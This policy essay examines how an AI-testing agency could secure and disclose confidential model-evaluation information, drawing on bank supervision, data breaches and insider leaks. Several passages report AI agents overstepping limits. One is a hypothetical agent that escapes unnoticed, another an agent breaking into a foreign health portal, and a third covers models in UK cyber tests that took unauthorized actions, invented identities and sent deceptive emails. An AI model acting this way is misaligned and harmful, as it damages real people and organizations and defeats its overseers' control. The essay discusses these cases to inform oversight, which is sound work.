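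A list would not settle every case, because the NSA might receive a report of a flaw in order to warn companies and then prefer to keep the flaw secret for spying. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. CAISI would need to tell developers whether the flaws they report can enter that process, because a developer that expects the government to use its findings as weapons might tell the software's maintainers first and the government later.

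### Other countries' AI institutes

National AI institutes have good reasons to share information with each other. Thurnherr argues that common testing standards would spare developers conflicting demands and save institutes from repeating one another's work. But some repetition is useful, since a second institute may catch the first one's mistake. Thurnherr would not share detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies with the wider network of institutes, because a leak could help someone steal a model.

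Sharing only with close allies is sensible for a report on how a thief entered a developer's building or computers. It would be a bad rule for an incident in which the developer's own agent broke into a foreign system, as happened to Australia's Medicare portal. The victim's government needs the details even if it is not a close ally. It does not need the developer's training methods, so the institute that holds the report can remove those and send the rest.

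Banking's equivalence test would also help with routine sharing. Before sending results abroad, an institute would ask whether the other country's records law could force their release, whether its legislature could demand them, and which other agencies could use them. The EU's AI Act requires only that a foreign regulator guarantee an "adequate" level of confidentiality, a looser standard than the one for banks. Britain's section 348 doesn't cover AISI, so a foreign institute would have to look at more general laws to judge whether Britain would keep its results confidential.

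Even if a foreign recipient has equivalent secrecy rules, the developer may not have consented to the sharing. It may have given CAISI a model on the understanding that only Americans would test it. CAISI could follow the European banking rule and require the recipient to get CAISI's agreement before passing results to a third country. It could also promise developers that anything revealing how a model works won't be passed on without their agreement.

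### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the June order, trusted partners get early use of a powerful model, which is far more sensitive than a report. A power company could use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals get a similar tool, but an employee of that company could also use it to attack somebody. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, so a hospital that the government turns down can't tell whether its security was too weak or its competitor had better connections.

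The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based," which presumably means they would depend on what an organization does, such as running a water system. The federation wants research centers to serve as outside assessors of the classified tests, but the centers would only advise, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The federation compares this to the federal program for approving cloud-computing services, in which outside assessors check a product before the government authorizes its use.

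If the government published its criteria for choosing partners, rejected applicants could fix their weaknesses and reapply, and favoritism would be easier to spot. But attackers could use the criteria to infer roughly which kinds of companies have the model. The government could reduce that risk by keeping the partners' names secret.

Partners should be chosen for their security as well as their function, because a water company can be important and badly secured. They should have to show that they can control which employees use the model and log what those employees do with it. The OCC's confidentiality agreements suggest further terms, such as requiring partners to tell the government about any breach and allowing the government to sue. Clauses requiring partners to return or destroy what they receive would matter less if the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer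 can switch off access.

### A wall between safety and punishment

The hardest decision is whether officials who receive safety information may share it with officials who punish companies or buy from them. Bank examiners may share what they learn with enforcement officials, but they can also demand the files if a banker holds back. AI developers in the United States can often withhold information, so a promise not to pass it to enforcement officials should increase their candor more than it would increase banks' candor. American aviation separates NASA, which receives pilots' reports, from the FAA, which enforces the rules.

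The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, might be about to buy the model in CAISI's report to handle patients' records. CAISI's engineers would know that an agent had escaped and that nobody had noticed for a week, but a complete wall would stop them from warning the department. Without any wall, though, the developer might never have told CAISI about the escape.

The purchasing department could avoid much of this problem by asking every bidder directly about escapes in the past year, with penalties for false answers. It would then learn of the week's delay from the company rather than from CAISI's file. An enforcement agency could likewise demand the developer's logs under its own powers. The wall would protect the report but not the underlying facts, so a company couldn't gain immunity by reporting to CAISI first.

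Asking for the information separately takes time, and officials may not know it exists. The wall between the two offices therefore needs exceptions for an imminent danger to life, a serious deliberate crime, and a developer that lies to its testers. A senior official outside both offices could decide within hours whether an exception applies, and record the reasons and exactly what information passed between them. The government should normally tell the developer afterward, unless doing so would help someone destroy evidence.

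Officials may still think the rules against sharing information are stricter than they are. In August 2001, FBI headquarters kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers, because of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission later found that everyone involved had been confused about those rules, which would have allowed the investigator to help. To avoid similar mistakes, CAISI's staff would need briefly worded exceptions, practice in using them, and someone to call at night.

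Developers may have the opposite worry, that the separation is too weak. The secretary of commerce oversees both CAISI and the export-control bureau, so separating the two would not keep information from the secretary. A written policy could forbid the secretary's office to ask for CAISI's files, but a later secretary could withdraw it. Congress could make the separation more durable by writing it into law or, as with pilots' reports, by having the most candid material sent to an agency that has no power over the companies.

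## Securing the information against hackers and insiders

Rules about who may read a record do not stop hackers, and they work only if the approved readers keep it confidential. American bank supervisors have had trouble with both hackers and insiders. In the largest recent failure, hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2023, and nobody at the agency noticed until early 2025.

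### The OCC email breach

On February 11, 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC about unusual activity between staff mailboxes and a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. The account had administrator-level privileges, so whoever controlled it could read many people's mail. The next day the agency confirmed that the access was unauthorized and disabled the account, according to its April letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

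The letter gave no starting date, but Banking Dive reported that a draft of the agency's letter to Congress, seen by Bloomberg, dated the access from May 2023. Jonathan V. Gould, the agency's new head, told Congress in his written testimony that the breach took "nearly two years to identify and halt" (*Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2025).

The intruders could read more than 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators, according to the draft letter reported in CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers. *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, a statement from the securities industry group SIFMA and its allies, estimates 148,000 emails. The OCC's April announcements did not give a number.

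The OCC (2025) told Congress on April 8 that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work. Such information could start a bank run if leaked. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings," which leaves open whether staff had already spotted the weakness.

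The OCC gave public notice of the breach on February 26, but several banks did not understand its extent until the press reported it in April, according to people cited in The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Banking Dive relayed. Citi continued, because it had not been emailing classified information. All these accounts come from unnamed sources.

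The banks could change how they shared information, but they could not refuse an examination. An AI company that has only a voluntary agreement with CAISI could stop sharing information entirely after a similar breach.

### What the regulators changed

In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed on a common way to handle "highly sensitive information." Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (in which a bank hires people to try to break into its systems), technical details of specific security weaknesses, and plans for replacing executives. The approach covers small community banks as well as large ones, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026).

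A bank must first say which requested documents it considers highly sensitive. Its examiners then discuss the claim with managers and decide whether they agree. If they do, they can read the document at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's system, or accept a redacted version or a summary. Examiners can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve. A bank that disagrees with the examiners can raise the matter with more senior officials at the agency.

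The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes this as 72 hours "after discovery," but under the statement itself, the period begins only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC confirmed the intrusion on February 12 but was still reading the stolen messages in mid-April to find out what they contained, so banks might not have learned of the breach much sooner under the new promise.

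Banks also cannot enforce the agencies' statement, because the agencies wrote that it creates no legal rights against them. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this with the binding rule that banks must report serious incidents within 36 hours.

SIFMA (2026) welcomed the July statement as practical and balanced. Bank groups had written that regulators should adopt "the same or substantially similar" security practices that they expect of banks, as American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* reported, but the statement does not commit regulators to this. The OCC says separately that it began work this fiscal year to align its own controls with the program its examiners use at banks.

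SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) describes the practices the industry wants as the norm. Banks would keep control of most sensitive material, including business strategy, internal audits and network diagrams. Before any file left the bank, the bank and the agency would agree in writing on where the agency would store it, who could open it and when the agency would destroy it. Penetration-test results would not leave the bank. The agencies accepted none of these proposals as a general rule.

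The agencies had good reason to refuse the last request. An examiner who cannot take copies cannot easily prove later what the bank showed her. The bank's own systems can also record which pages she opens, so managers may learn what worries her before she finishes. But the request for written terms on storage and deletion seems reasonable, and would place little burden on the agencies.

Outsiders still have few ways to judge whether the OCC is secure. Its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) says the agency has tightened its Microsoft settings, added monitoring and retained three security firms. The report also cites a Level 4 rating, the second highest of five, in the agency's fiscal 2025 security audit. A good audit rating is weak evidence that nobody has broken in, since the intruders were still reading the agency's email when that fiscal year began in October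 2024. An assessment in April 2025 found no advanced intruder on the computers at the agency's own sites, but the breached account had existed only in the cloud.

### Leaks by insiders

Someone who already has permission to read the material can steal it without defeating any of these controls. Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the New York Fed, joined Goldman Sachs in 2014 to help advise banks. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, passed him confidential documents, which Bansal used in his new job. That September another Goldman employee noticed and alerted the firm's compliance staff, and Goldman told the authorities.

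Goldman dismissed Bansal and his supervisor. It paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The Federal Reserve found that Goldman staff had also used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win clients. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property, under the statute that the OCC now proposes to stop citing in its rules. Both received probation and community service, and the court fined Bansal $5,000 and Gross $2,000.

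The leak came to light because someone at the receiving firm recognized the material and reported it, not because the New York Fed caught its own employee. Large fines on firms give their compliance departments a reason to encourage such reports, whereas the personal penalties were small compared with what a banker might hope to earn from inside knowledge. The same thing could easily happen in AI if a government tester took a job at a developer. A developer that finds a rival's test results on a new employee's laptop should face a heavy penalty if it uses them and a much lighter one if it reports them.

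Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives banks' suspicious activity reports. In October 2017 she began photographing such reports and sending them to a BuzzFeed News journalist through an encrypted app. Agents arrested her a year later, after BuzzFeed had published a series of articles based on the reports, and found her carrying a flash drive of similar files. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

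Journalists still had the files after her arrest. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports covering some $2 trillion in transactions. The stories showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they had reported as suspicious.

Edwards said that she was exposing wrongdoing and that she had first complained through official channels. The threat of prison is unlikely to stop someone who believes the public is in danger, and an official who thinks her agency is hiding a dangerous AI model may well believe that. An independent inspector who can read the same files and make the agency respond would probably prevent more leaks of this kind than longer prison sentences would. Her case also shows the limits of controls on copying, since a system can block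 downloads and still not stop a person from photographing the screen.

### Where AI material should stay

The bank agencies prefer to read records rather than copy them, and this approach would also suit a developer's most dangerous records, such as transcripts of successful attacks. Officials can examine such material in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of it leaves the developer.

**Review at the company** exposes the information least. Officials read transcripts on the developer's machines, in a room without phones, and take away only their conclusions. Because the developer could alter a file afterward, officials could keep a short code computed from each file, as they might for the model itself, and check the file against it if they later needed the file as evidence. The code would not reveal any attack the file describes.

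This leaves the material only as safe as the developer's own computers, which the government can help secure. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June 2026 national security memorandum directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI.

Officials can learn what the model would do in a new test, which old transcripts can't show, by **testing on the company's computers**. They send questions to the model while the developer keeps the weights. This exposes the government's questions to the developer, which can record them and could train its next model on them. For a test about biological or nuclear weapons, the questions may themselves be secret.

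A similar arrangement has worked for social media. In a project of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online, outside researchers studied the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion without receiving the underlying data. They sent code to each company, which approved it, ran it and returned the results. The approval step protects the companies, but it also lets them see what the researchers want to know.

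#### How a secure enclave hides both sides' data

A **secure enclave** is a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the owner of the machine. It would let a government test a model without seeing the weights and without showing the developer its questions:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may release, such as the score alone.
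2. The developer encrypts its model and the government encrypts its questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The chip loads the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly what it has loaded.
4. Each side checks that the statement matches the agreed program, then sends its key directly to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the model and questions inside itself, runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

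In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with AISI and Anthropic, using an Nvidia chip of the type that runs large AI models. They used the old public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as harmless stand-ins. The trial showed that the steps work together, but not that a frontier developer would put its newest model into such a system. In 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. It gave outsiders a signed record of which model, program and questions produced the score.

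Cryptographers can also prove a model's score without a special chip. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated proofs that a model with hidden weights had achieved a stated score. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method suited small models much better than frontier ones.

Enclaves also have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and showed that they could forge attestations. The attack required physical access to the machine, so neither the developer nor the government should house it alone. A neutral data center with guards from both sides would be safer.

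More fundamentally, evaluators often need more than a score. In the earlier example of a hacking test with a 40% score, an enclave that released only the score would have hidden the five crashes. The program could also release a count of crashes, but only if its designers had thought of crashes beforehand. Enclaves therefore suit fixed lists of questions better than long hacking tests, where evaluators do not know in advance what will go wrong.

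#### Classified systems and ordinary transfer

A **classified government system** lets cleared officials use secret questions and see everything the model does. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing an Anthropic model in a classified setting in 2024. But if the model runs on the government's own computers, the developer has to worry about a second copy that it cannot monitor. Few of the developer's engineers will have the clearances needed to help when a test breaks down.

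Classification does not prevent insider leaks either. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified documents online before his arrest in 2023. His superiors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job, but he kept his access. The severe penalty for leaking, in his case 15 years in prison, did not deter him.

The NNSA and Anthropic also worked together without sharing their most sensitive information. They wanted a filter to detect people asking Claude for help with nuclear weapons, but the NNSA could not share classified knowledge and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations. The NNSA instead wrote an unclassified list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build the filter and test it on several hundred invented prompts. The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless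 ones, but real prompts may be harder to classify.

**Ordinary transfer**, by email or an agency's web portal, exposes the most. The agency gets a copy that staff may forward, back up and forget to delete, and the OCC breach shows how long an intruder can keep reading it. It is still the right choice for urgent notices, such as a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's systems, as long as the developer leaves out the steps of the attack.

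One company's submission might therefore travel in several ways:

| Material | How officials see it | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of successful attacks | At the company | Findings and file codes |
| Answers to secret biological questions | In an enclave, or on a classified system if officials must read them | Score and agreed error counts |
| First notice that an agent has escaped | Encrypted message | The notice, without attack steps |
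| Description of a test the developer has already published | Ordinary transfer | The whole document |

### How the number of copies changes the risk

The benefit of keeping fewer copies is easy to underestimate because each additional reader seems to add little danger. Suppose a developer has a file describing 12 working attacks. If it emails the file to CAISI, 40 people at several agencies will end up with a copy, whereas only eight of the developer's own engineers will have one if officials read it at the company.

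If 40 people hold a file and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or choice, the chance of a leak that year is about 18% (1 − 0.995^40). With eight holders, it is about 4%. But eight people who keep the file for five years run the same 18% risk as 40 who keep it for one, which is a good argument for deleting files on a fixed date.

In practice the chances are not independent. The OCC's intruders could read the mail of 103 regulators through a single account. Suppose the holders in the example share an email system that has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, on top of their individual risks. The total yearly risk is then about 20% for 40 holders and 6% for eight. Removing 32 people still helps a great deal, but even a single remaining holder would face the 2% risk, which can only be removed by taking the file off the shared system.

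The risk that one person leaks also depends on who else has access. Someone who is one of 40 readers may expect to escape suspicion, while one of eight knows that investigators would soon question her. The 0.5% figure would then be too low for the larger group and too high for the smaller one. But if the eight all work in one office, a grievance or a careless habit can spread among them. An agency can't measure these effects well enough to put much trust in the exact percentages, but it can record who opens each file and check the log without waiting for a leak to appear in the press.

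## Deciding what to tell the public

Secrecy helps a supervising agency get frank answers and keeps attack methods away from criminals. But it also means fewer people can notice when the agency misreads a test, fails to act on a warning or favors one company over another. The officials who decide what to keep secret are often those with the most to lose from publication.

### What bank supervisors publish

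American bank supervisors publish some of their information about a bank and keep the rest private. They regularly publish their formal enforcement orders, so anyone can read that the OCC has told a named bank to raise more capital. The Federal Reserve also publishes stress-test results, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and how much capital it would have left. Supervisors keep their ratings, examination reports and matters requiring attention private.

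Supervisors also publish totals without naming individual banks. Every quarter the FDIC reports the number of "problem banks," those with a composite rating of 4 or 5, and their combined assets. Even totals can reveal something about individual banks. In the last quarter of 2021, the number of problem banks fell by two, to 44, while their combined assets jumped from about $51 billion to $170 billion, so readers could infer that at least one very large bank had joined the list. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so it would be even easier to infer facts about one of them from an average or a total.

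Congress requires a two-part report for one kind of bank examination, which assesses how well a bank serves poorer neighborhoods. The public section includes a rating, and the confidential section contains customers' names and remarks too sensitive or speculative to release. A poor rating embarrasses the bank but gives depositors no reason to withdraw their money.

### What happened when enforcement orders became public

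Before 1989, US bank supervisors generally kept their enforcement orders secret. Congress required them to publish the orders that year, during the savings and loan crisis, when hundreds of mortgage lenders failed. An agency may delay publishing an order for a reasonable time, but only if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

*Observing Enforcement* (2022), by the accounting scholars Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy, compares orders against banks from before and after supervisors began publishing them. After the change, supervisors issued more orders and stepped in sooner. They also relied more on signals outsiders could see, such as a bank's published accounts. The orders became more complex and contained more boilerplate.

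The 1989 law applied to all banks at once, so the study had no unaffected banks to use as a comparison. The law also strengthened supervisors' powers, and the crisis gave them more to do. Kleymenova and Tomy tested whether the crisis explained their results and found that it did not. They also found larger changes in counties where more people read newspapers. A banking crisis alone would not obviously produce that pattern, which suggests that supervisors were responding to the prospect of public scrutiny.

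Banks under an order lost uninsured deposits after the change, especially if the press covered them. Their capital and loan quality improved, but those that failed did so faster. Publicity may have driven away money that a recovering bank needed, or supervisors may have closed hopeless banks sooner, which usually costs the insurance fund less.

An AI testing agency would probably react to publicity in similar ways. Publicity would give it more reason to act on a bad result, but its staff might prefer a score they could defend in public to a well-founded suspicion that would be harder to defend. Bank regulators limit this problem by keeping the examiner's frank report private and publishing only the formal order. CAISI could likewise send a developer a candid letter and publish a short summary.

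### When publishing a test result helps

In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), the finance and accounting scholars Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra concluded that publishing the results is good for financial stability on balance, because the tests reveal things about banks that investors can't find out for themselves. But they identified four ways publication can do harm.

Public disclosure can destroy arrangements for sharing risk. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose $10 billion next year but not which one. Each would agree to pay $1 billion toward the loss, whichever bank suffers it. If a supervisor names the bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to take part and the tenth bears the whole loss.

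Publishing test results also tempts managers to put doing well on the test ahead of running the bank well. Investors may overreact to a published result because each expects the others to act on it. Traders who can read the official result may stop doing their own research, and supervisors then learn less from market prices.

Publishing bank test results helped in 2009, when investors distrusted every large American bank because they could not tell which ones were weak. The Federal Reserve tested 19 of them and announced in May that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so of extra capital. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever the banks could not raise from investors. Confidence recovered, though other rescue measures were also under way. European regulators had less success in July 2010, when they passed Ireland's two largest banks. By November, Ireland needed an international rescue,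 largely because of its banks.

A published result therefore seems most useful when people trust the test and somebody is ready to deal with the weakness it finds. For AI, that means publishing a score together with advice for the people who defend networks. The danger of managers chasing the score applies directly to AI, since a developer can train a model on anything resembling the test. Outside researchers might also test a model less if they treated the government's score as final. The risk-sharing argument matters much less, because AI developers do not insure one another.

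### The Silicon Valley Bank records

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw tens of billions of dollars in a day. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with examination letters and ratings it normally keeps secret.

The records showed that supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had issued six findings about how it managed its ability to meet withdrawals, but they still rated it satisfactory in that area. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank fix its risk management and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. They had also planned to lower its interest-rate risk rating, but the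 bank failed before they did.

The Federal Reserve said it made an exception because the bank's failure had threatened the wider financial system. The government had used an emergency power to protect all the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insured limit. The usual objection to publication was also weaker than for an open bank, because disclosure could hardly start a run on a bank that had already failed.

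If the bank had survived, few outsiders could have known how slowly the supervisors acted. Even in the release, the Federal Reserve chose which records about itself to publish. Michelle Bowman, another member of its board, objected that a single board member had directed the review, and she called for an independent one.

An AI agency could adopt a similar trigger by promising to publish its own timeline after any incident that kills people or disables vital services. Unlike Silicon Valley Bank, the developer would probably still be in business, and the attack methods would still work. The agency would have to leave those methods out of the timeline, but it could say when it received each warning and what it did next.

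### The pause on CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials had told CAISI, the US government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The Journal's sources linked the directive to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

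CAISI was still publishing assessments in July, when it and AISI issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights (CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment gave an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name them in the text. It also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks.

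A decent security argument supports treating Kimi K3 differently. Once anyone can download a model, attackers can test it themselves, so publishing an official score mainly helps defenders. But attackers can also test an American model after its public release, though they must first get past its safeguards. An agency that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products but not domestic ones will look biased even if its reasons are sound.

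Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings even on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such evaluations as appropriate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

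CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the unit. Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. If CAISI still published its scores and methods, outsiders could look for signs of interference. Without them, critics can't prove their suspicion and the White House can't easily refute it.

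### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In early November, the government refused to release the text in the public-records case.

Officials have explained the secrecy only in general terms, mainly by citing national security. The best argument for it is probably that a developer who knew the exact score at which a model becomes "covered" could keep its model just below that score. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the test which attacks worry the NSA most. A list of the trusted partners would show thieves where to find a powerful model before its release.

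These arguments support keeping the test questions, the cutoff score and the partners' names secret. They are much weaker for the rest of the framework, because the companies with the most reason to exploit it have already seen it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House meeting in August. A source told her that only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

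Press reports suggest the framework covers "state-of-the-art" closed models that pose a "national-security risk," but the same source said officials had not clearly defined either term. An adversary would gain little from terms this vague, but they would leave the officials who apply them plenty of room to favor one company over another.

Smaller developers worry that the framework will entrench the largest ones. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of these models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit one, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exclusion could also help these developers, since they would face fewer hurdles before a release. They can't judge which effect will be larger without reading the rules.

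Businesses that build on other companies' models have a similar complaint. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for the public-records suit, described how Rothrock's small legal-software company lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models. He has since had to consider moving engineers from product work to building backups, without knowing what might trigger another suspension. He also objected that companies inside the framework know its rules while their competitors do not. Rothrock is not neutral, because he competes with firms that may be trusted partners, but he asked only to see the rules and did not oppose strict ones.

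Both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Protect Democracy argues that the administration has previously used regulation to play companies off against each other. None of them has shown that the framework favors anyone. The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the criteria and showing that it applies them evenly.

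### What Britain published

On December 1, 2026, AISI published information that American agencies have kept to themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) named two OpenAI models that had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no route that its designers left open for an attacker. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs.

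AISI also explained why the result might overstate the danger, which readers could not have learned from the score alone. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than intended.

AISI's report let the public compare OpenAI's account of Astra with a government's test. Its findings supported the company's rating of the model as Critical. Both models were already public, so the report did not reveal an unannounced product. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design of AISI's harder tests, responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

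AISI has also disclosed its own failures. During its cyber tests in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, Nolan reports. They invented identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It published an incident report and, on October 1, described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

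AISI has no legal power to demand models, yet it publishes test results for models from companies that could stop cooperating. This weakens the claim that testers must keep results secret to retain access, but doesn't refute it, since outsiders can't see what AISI left out or which companies declined a test. AISI's reports also make it harder to defend the US government's silence about the same models, because hiding a result keeps little from attackers once an ally has published a similar one.

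### What to publish, and when

The argument over the American framework often treats publication as a single choice, but a government can make separate decisions about the rules, the fact that it tested a model, the result, the method and the company's data. For a released model, reasonable defaults might be:

| Information | Default | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Publish all but the exact cutoff score | Before they take effect | Companies can't follow rules they haven't read |
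| The fact of a test | Publish the model's name, the agency, the dates and the access it had | On the day of the model's release | Earlier notice could reveal an unannounced product |
| The result | Publish the score and its uncertainty; for biological weapons, say only whether the model crossed the threshold | Within 30 days of release, or 90 if defenders need time | People at risk need to prepare |
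| The method | Publish the time limits, tools, number of attempts and safeguards; hold back the questions | With the result; the questions after the agency retires them, if they are harmless | Readers can't interpret a bare score |
| The company's data | Withhold | Software flaws after repair; business secrets only after a review at five years | Publication could help attackers or competitors |

The exact periods are judgment calls. Ninety days has a precedent in software security, where Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. An AI agency that wanted more than 90 days should have to justify the delay in writing and set an end date, as bank supervisors must justify delaying publication of an enforcement order. Otherwise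 a temporary pause like CAISI's can continue indefinitely without anyone having to justify it.

If the government publishes a list of the models it has tested, readers will notice which ones are missing, and developers will feel pressure to join a testing scheme that is meant to be voluntary. That pressure seems acceptable as long as the rules are public and small developers can also get their models tested. If they can't, the list would make their products look worse just because the government lacked the staff to test them.

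Deciding whether to publish the method requires the most care. The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress-test models secret, partly because it feared that banks would all buy the assets for which the models projected small losses, and would then all suffer if those projections were wrong. Banks complained that the secrecy kept them from challenging the calculations. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models.

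Governments face the same conflict when deciding whether to publish AI tests. Jake Taylor, whom Protect Democracy (2026) credits with establishing CAISI at NIST, argues that the government needs public, standardized testing tools. Outsiders could find faults in a public test, but OpenAI had to build a private version of ExploitBench because Astra might have seen the answers to the public one. An agency could publish a sample of each kind of question and withhold enough others to detect whether a model had only memorized the sample.

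The default of withholding company data should not cover every embarrassing fact a company submits. In the imaginary report to CAISI, the prompts that defeat the safeguards should stay secret while they still work. But the developer's week-long failure to notice an escaped agent would not help an attacker once the developer had improved its monitoring. CAISI could let the developer announce that failure first, and publish a short account itself if the developer had said nothing after 90 days. Developers may volunteer less if they know that their mistakes will eventually become public. The delay and the chance to speak first should reduce this problem but would not eliminate it.

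### Review where the public can't look

Some material would stay secret under any sensible rule, so somebody outside the agency needs to read it. Legislators are an obvious choice, but so far they have mostly written letters. In June, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain why officials had blocked the reports. CAISI was still not publishing in November.

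A legal duty would be harder to ignore than a letter. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, according to FedScoop, and Congress could add a publication schedule to it. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Fortune that this would let people see and question decisions, which they can't do when national security agencies make them.

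Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can read files that the public can't. But the Commerce Department and the NSA each have their own, and the White House offices involved in the framework have none, so no single inspector could follow a model through the whole process. Inspectors are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president, whose agencies they investigate. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

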